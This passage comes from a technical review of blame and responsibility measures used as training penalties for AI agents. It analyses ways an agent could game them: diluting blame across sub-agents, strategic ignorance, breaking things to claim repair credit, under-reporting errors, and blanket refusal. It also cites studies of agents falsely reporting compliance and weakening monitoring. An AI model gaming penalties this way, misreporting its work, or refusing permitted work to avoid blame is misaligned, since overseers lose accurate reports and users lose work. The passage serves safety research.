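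A separate simulation tested whether the method can tell which car influences which. Of three cars, B sometimes copied A and C sometimes copied B. All three also shared a hidden preference, which made their actions look alike even without copying. When the cars copied 20% of the time, CARGO almost always found the two real influences and reported each false one in at most 1% of cases. When they copied 10% of the time, it still found the real influences in over 90% of cases, but in 68% it also reported a direct influence of A on C that did not exist. Such errors matter because influence determines how much a danger to another vehicle counts towards a car's responsibility.

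CARGO also rewards a car for prompting others to act in ways that help the group. It measures how much the other car's action helped by using the same kind of comparison Foerster and colleagues introduced. In medium traffic, the full method succeeded in 50.7% of runs, compared with 34.7% when it rewarded influence regardless of helpfulness and 16.7% when it rewarded helpfulness regardless of influence.

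Neither test shows whether the car with the highest responsibility score was actually at fault. Teng and colleagues list identifying the source of responsibility among the things they test, but report no result for it.

### How the signals differ from the formal definitions

None of the three systems tests whether an action was an actual cause by changing the action while holding other facts at their actual values. Each uses a substitute for the causal model that this test requires.

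| Part of the formal theories | ECHO | FAULT | CARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | A judge's reading of the run | Association between errors and failure | Learned predictions of the next few steps |
| How much each action matters | Equal shares by convention | Prices from regression | Excess risk, weighted by influence |
| What the agent could know | What it could see before acting | No restriction | More than the agent could see |
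| Alternative actions | A feasible response, for missed corrections | None | A safer version of the current policy |

One reason for the substitutes is that they need less computation. ECHO's training used 7,200 runs, with at most nine requests to the judge per run. Testing ten actions in every run, with ten reruns per action, would add 720,000 runs, each of which could last dozens of steps.

The file-deletion example shows what the substitutions change. For ECHO, suppose the agent's two requirements are to free disk space and not to lose any files, and the deletion tool's description says to check for a backup first. For CARGO's measure, suppose losing the files has a cost of 1, the agent's current policy is equally likely to delete the files or leave them, and risk is the average of the worst quarter of outcomes. Each row uses a different scale, so the numbers can only be compared within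 a row.

| Measure of the careless deletion | No backup, files lost | Backup exists, files safe |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of blame | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ECHO, before its final adjustments | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| ECHO, if no visible rule requires a check | 0 | 0 |
| FAULT | Depends on the price | The same |
| CARGO's measure of avoidable risk | 0.11 | 0.11 |

ECHO's penalty depends partly on luck, because most of it reflects the damage. The purge job does not change the penalty if the judge attributes the loss to the deletion.

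FAULT penalizes the agent heavily for deleting files even when the purge job would have destroyed them anyway. Suppose that all eight runs in a group start from the same server, and that the agent deletes the files in some runs and leaves them alone in others. If there is a backup, every run succeeds. If there is no backup and the purge job is scheduled, every run fails. The regression uses only groups with mixed results, so it excludes both kinds of group. The remaining groups have no backup and no purge job, so the files are lost only in the runs where the agent deletes them. FAULT then applies the resulting large penalty in every situation.

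In this case, association gives a sensible verdict where the but-for test fails, because the penalty comes from situations where the but-for test works. But the verdict is about a type of action, so FAULT would apply the same penalty when an unchecked deletion was harmless or even necessary. The agent must also recognise the deletion as an error.

The experiments measured how well agents completed household, shopping, search and customer-service tasks, and how safely simulated cars merged. People had decided in advance what counted as success or damage in each task. An agent that bought the right item by deceiving a supplier would therefore succeed. If no visible rule forbade the deception, ECHO would have no requirement to enforce. FAULT could penalize the deception only if it was among FAULT's types of error and runs with deception failed more often. None of the three papers tests whether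 training on judgements of responsibility makes an agent less willing to harm people when harm would help it succeed.

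## How an agent could lower its blame without acting better

Once a measure of blame becomes a penalty in training, an agent can reduce the penalty either by behaving better or by changing another input to the formula: how many others acted, what the agent believed, what would have happened anyway, or what somebody reported. The agent doesn't have to plan this, because training makes low-penalty behaviour more likely whatever the reason for the low penalty. The arguments about each formula below are calculations, not findings about trained agents. Where researchers have observed an effect, the text names the study.

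### Spreading one act over many agents

Suppose an agent starts n sub-agents that all send the command to delete the files at the same moment. There is no purge job or backup, and any one command is enough. A sub-agent's command becomes decisive only if the other n − 1 are removed, so its Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility is 1/n. With ten sub-agents, each has a degree of 0.1. If all ten commands had been necessary, each would have a degree of 1. A penalty based on this measure is therefore smaller for redundant damage than for damage that any one sub-agent could have stopped.

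Adding more agents lowers Beckers's degree only once. An agent that knows there is no backup and deletes the files alone has a degree of 1 + α. If it is certain that others will also delete the files, its degree is α, whether there are two others or a hundred.

Spreading an act across sub-agents lowers the agent's penalty when the model leaves out the decision to start them, or when the developer averages the degrees instead of adding them. If the model includes that decision, it has a degree of 1 because it is decisive by itself. If the developer trains one network on all ten sub-agents' actions, the ten penalties of 0.1 add up to 1, the same total as without spreading.

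*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* proposes a rule against one kind of dilution, the one that gave both assassins the same degree: an agent must not be able to lower its degree by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change to prevent the outcome. The rule ignores only the agent's own extra actions, so its effect depends on whether the sub-agents count as one agent:

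| Ten sub-agents | Adapted Chockler–Halpern rule | With the rule against dilution |
|---|---|---|
| All delete at once, scored separately | 0.1 each | 0.1 each |
| All delete at once, scored as one agent | 1 | 1 |
| One deletes, nine would have done so later, scored separately | 0.1 for the first | 0.1 for the first |
| One deletes, nine would have done so later, scored as one agent | 0.1 | 1 |

The rule changes only the last row. In the first and third rows, the developer would have to recognise that ten separate programs are really one agent.

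The same proposal averages an agent's scores over all the causes of an outcome, so an agent can also lower its responsibility by adding causes. Suppose the agent asks ten others to approve the deletion, any of whom could refuse, and all approve. The request and the ten approvals are then eleven causes, each on its own. With equal weights, the requesting agent's degree of responsibility is 1/11, whereas the older rule takes its highest score, which is 1. The average is the same whether the ten are careful people or copies of the agent that approve everything, although only asking careful people improves the agent's conduct. The definition allows different weights for each agent, so a developer could count only the causes in which the agent took part.

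### Not looking

An agent that is certain a backup exists has a degree of blame of 0 for deleting the files. But skipping the check for a backup does not lower the average blame of an agent with accurate probabilities. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that no backup exists and deletes without checking, its blame is 0.1. If it checks and deletes anyway, its blame is 1 in one case out of ten and 0 in the others, which also averages 0.1. If it checks and keeps the files whenever there is no backup, its blame is 0.

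An agent starts to benefit from ignorance if the developer penalizes only runs that end in a loss. The agent that never checks then receives a penalty of 0.1 in a tenth of its runs, or 0.01 on average. The agent that checks and deletes anyway receives a penalty of 1 in a tenth of its runs, or 0.1 on average. An agent also benefits from ignorance if the developer takes the probabilities from the agent's own statements, because an agent that always claims to be certain of a backup is never to blame.

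Judging the agent by what it should have known removes the advantage of claiming certainty only if someone specifies the right checks. If the agent only has to run a command that lists backups, it escapes blame even when the listed backup turns out to be empty. If it has to do a trial restoration before every deletion, routine cleanup becomes very slow. A developer could instead judge the agent by how often backups are missing across many servers. This also removes the advantage, but it ignores what a careful agent could have learned about the particular server.

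ECHO, Diao and colleagues' method for judging an action only by what the agent could see, has a related weakness. Suppose a faulty catalogue gives a shopping agent the wrong product code. ECHO assigns the agent no blame for the catalogue's error and assesses only how the agent responds once the mismatch appears. If the agent never opens the page that shows the mismatch, there is no response to assess, and only the final reward can discourage the wrong purchase.

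### Making the outcome certain first

Under a pure probability test, an agent that is certain the outcome will happen anyway has no blame for bringing it about. An agent that acts over several steps can create that certainty itself. Suppose there is no purge job until the agent schedules one, and the agent then deletes the files itself. When it schedules the job, it already expects to delete the files, so the job does not make their loss more likely. When it deletes them, the job is already scheduled, so the deletion does not make their loss more likely either. Each step has a degree of blameworthiness of 0, though together they raise the probability of loss from 0 to 0.1.

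Comparing the whole plan with doing nothing restores the 0.1 but does not divide it between the steps. The Shapley value, with the steps as players, assigns 0.05 to each step. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the deletion still counts as a cause of any loss, because the purge job destroyed nothing.

An agent can similarly lower its share of responsibility by giving up the ability to prevent harm, as the car with worn tyres did at the snowy junction. If neither car brakes and car 2's brakes would have failed with probability f, the formula from Mu and Najib gives these shares:

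- Car 1: 0.4 + 0.4f
- Car 2: 0.6 × (1 − f)

If car 2 has no working brakes, its share is 0 and car 1's rises to 0.8. By this calculation, a car with useless brakes could benefit from not braking and receive no penalty.

Starting the model early enough to include the car's maintenance corrects this case. Likewise, if the comparison begins before the agent schedules the purge job, the agent cannot use the job as an excuse. The developer still has to decide how far back to start, and a log that begins with the accident may omit the earlier choice.

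### Causing a problem and repairing it

ECHO limits the credit for repairing an error to half the penalty for making it, to stop an agent from gaining by breaking things and fixing them. The limit has to allow for clipping, a standard technique that restricts how strongly a single update can respond to a change in an action's probability. With ECHO's settings, clipping can make a credit count for up to 1.2 times its value and a penalty for as little as 0.8 times. For a penalty of 1 and the maximum credit of 0.5, the worst case is 0.5 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.2, which is still a net penalty. A limit of two-thirds of the penalty would bring the worst case to 0.

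Diao and colleagues prove this bound for a fixed run in which the judge has correctly identified the source of every repaired problem. If the judge misses the original error or cannot tell where the problem came from, the mistake is harmless because the repair earns nothing. The harm comes when the judge treats the agent's own error as an outside fault, since repairing those earns full credit. Suppose an agent sends so many requests that a service fails, and then restores it. ECHO requires a record of the outage and gives credit only once for each incident, but the record may not show why the service failed.

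Even with correct attribution, the bound limits a run's score but not the agent's later behaviour, because the same network produces both errors and repairs. Diao and colleagues conclude that researchers need to measure how often trained agents introduce errors and how often they repair them.

ECHO's limit on the total penalty for a run can also reduce the blame assigned to a serious error. An irreversible payment error has a weight of 0.625 when it is the only error. If the agent also makes four harmless but distinct errors, such as badly formed requests, each adds 0.25 and the total is 1.625. ECHO scales the total down to 1, which cuts the weight of the payment error to 0.38. The agent's total penalty still rises from 0.625 to 1, but further errors add nothing to it.

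### Reporting fewer errors

An agent that diagnoses its own runs can avoid penalties by reporting fewer errors. In FAULT, Zhu and colleagues remove the direct incentive to do this by giving the diagnosis text no policy gradient. The penalties directly change only the probabilities of the agent's responses during the task, not those of the words in its diagnosis.

The same network writes both, so training on the task can still change how it diagnoses. When diagnosing, the agent also reads what it wrote at each step, and the penalties do affect that text. If calling a pointless return to the fridge "double-checking" makes the agent less likely to report an error later, training will make that description more common.

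The available evidence does not show the agent becoming more lenient. During reinforcement learning, it went from finding 0.66 of the teacher's broad error types to finding 0.71, and the share of its reports outside the agreed list fell from 0.32 to 0.16. These figures come from one training run and measure agreement with a teacher model, so they do not show whether the agent had learned to describe its steps in ways that are harder to fault.

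A developer could use a frozen copy of the network for the diagnoses. A version that did this solved 82.8% of the ALFWorld household tasks, compared with 91.0% for the full method, but it also kept the strength of the penalties constant. The version with constant penalties and a shared diagnoser solved 79.1%, so freezing the diagnoser may not have lowered the success rate.

Two other rules in FAULT leave room for lower penalties:

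- Because FAULT divides by the number of steps, adding ten harmless steps to a ten-step run would halve its error rate. In practice, runs became shorter. They averaged 12 steps near the end of training, compared with about 22 under GRPO.
- If too few of the three diagnoses are readable, or most of the readable ones misreport whether the task succeeded, the run gets the average score of runs with the same result. A run with more errors than average would benefit. If it has no usable error locations, the whole penalty falls on its last step, which may have been sound.

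### Refusing to act

The simplest way to avoid blame for deleting files is never to delete any. If the agent can only delete the files or leave them, leaving them has a degree of blameworthiness of 0 for their loss. If it could also have copied them elsewhere with no downside, leaving them has a degree of 0.05, because the purge job might destroy them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition therefore counts omissions only when the model includes the action the agent should have taken.

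The developer also has to penalize the agent for not doing its job. An agent that leaves the files alone has a degree of blameworthiness of 1 for the outcome "the disk stays full". Suppose the agent can't copy the files, and the developer counts losing them as w times as bad as a full disk. The penalty is then 0.05w for careless deletion and 1 for refusal, so the agent will refuse if w is greater than 20. Neither the causal model nor the definition of blameworthiness determines what w should be.

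Declining to act is sometimes the right choice. In one of ECHO's case studies, a user asked for an email to be sent to "Mom" but gave no address. The original Qwen3 model invented one, while the trained model asked for it. ECHO's rules treat asking as free of error, even though no email was sent. But an agent that asks a question before every action might also avoid ECHO's penalties, and then only the final reward would push it to finish the task.

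An agent can also refuse to take part in something harmful without telling anyone about it, and it will appear blameless if the model of the situation has no variable for reporting. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a study of agents trained on collective rewards, the agents refused throughout training to take control from humans, approve unsafe products or join a cyberattack. But their reporting of such situations to humans declined in two of the three oversight scenarios. Late in training, only 70% of the cyberattack runs included an agent that considered alerting the evaluation team. Reporting may have declined because training never rewarded the agents for reporting to anyone outside their group, but the experiments do not isolate the cause.

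### Training models to report their own misconduct

Many of these remedies need an accurate account of what the agent did, and its own report may not provide one. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents mentioned only about one in eleven of their actions in their reports, regardless of how the session went. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports of agents that had broken a rule. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 cases, Muse Glimmer 30B in 12 of 19, and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10. Models with more violations tended to disclose them less often. In October 2026, ABC News reported that, according to OpenAI, an agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

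Training can make such admissions more likely. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether it had been correct. They then gave both the original and trained models long tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told them not to reveal it. When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret objective. The trained model almost always admitted it, and falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of control cases. Follow-up questions brought out 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

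The trained model pursued its secret objectives about as successfully as it had before training. It admitted what it had been told to do whether or not it had succeeded, so its admission does not establish that it caused an outcome. Asking whether its conduct was harmful worked less well than asking about hidden objectives.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe training a model to write a second output, a confession, after it finishes a task. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps any reward it gained by cheating on the task. They argue that an honest admission is easier to write and to verify than an elaborate lie. Even if a lie would fool the judge half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

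In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with set numbers of words for a weak judge model that was bad at counting. It learned to put false word counts after its sentences, and the judge became worse at detecting failures in its answers. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, whose accuracy eventually rose to nearly 100%. But Barak and colleagues found that models confess less reliably when they break a rule out of confusion than when they break it intentionally. An agent that deletes files because it wrongly believes there is a backup is therefore a harder case for confessions than one that knowingly cheats. A model may also fail to mention problems that nobody thought to ask about.

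Using confessions to decide penalties would weaken the incentive to be honest. Suppose an accepted confession earns a reward of 1, and the judge accepts an honest admission nine times in ten and a false denial half the time. If misconduct brings a penalty of p whenever the agent admits it or the judge detects it, an honest admission has an expected reward of 0.9 − p and a false denial 0.5 − 0.5p, so honesty earns more only if p is below 0.8. A developer could reduce the conflict by training the confession only on honesty and the agent's actions only on the penalty, much as FAULT separates its diagnoses from its actions, although the same network would still produce both.
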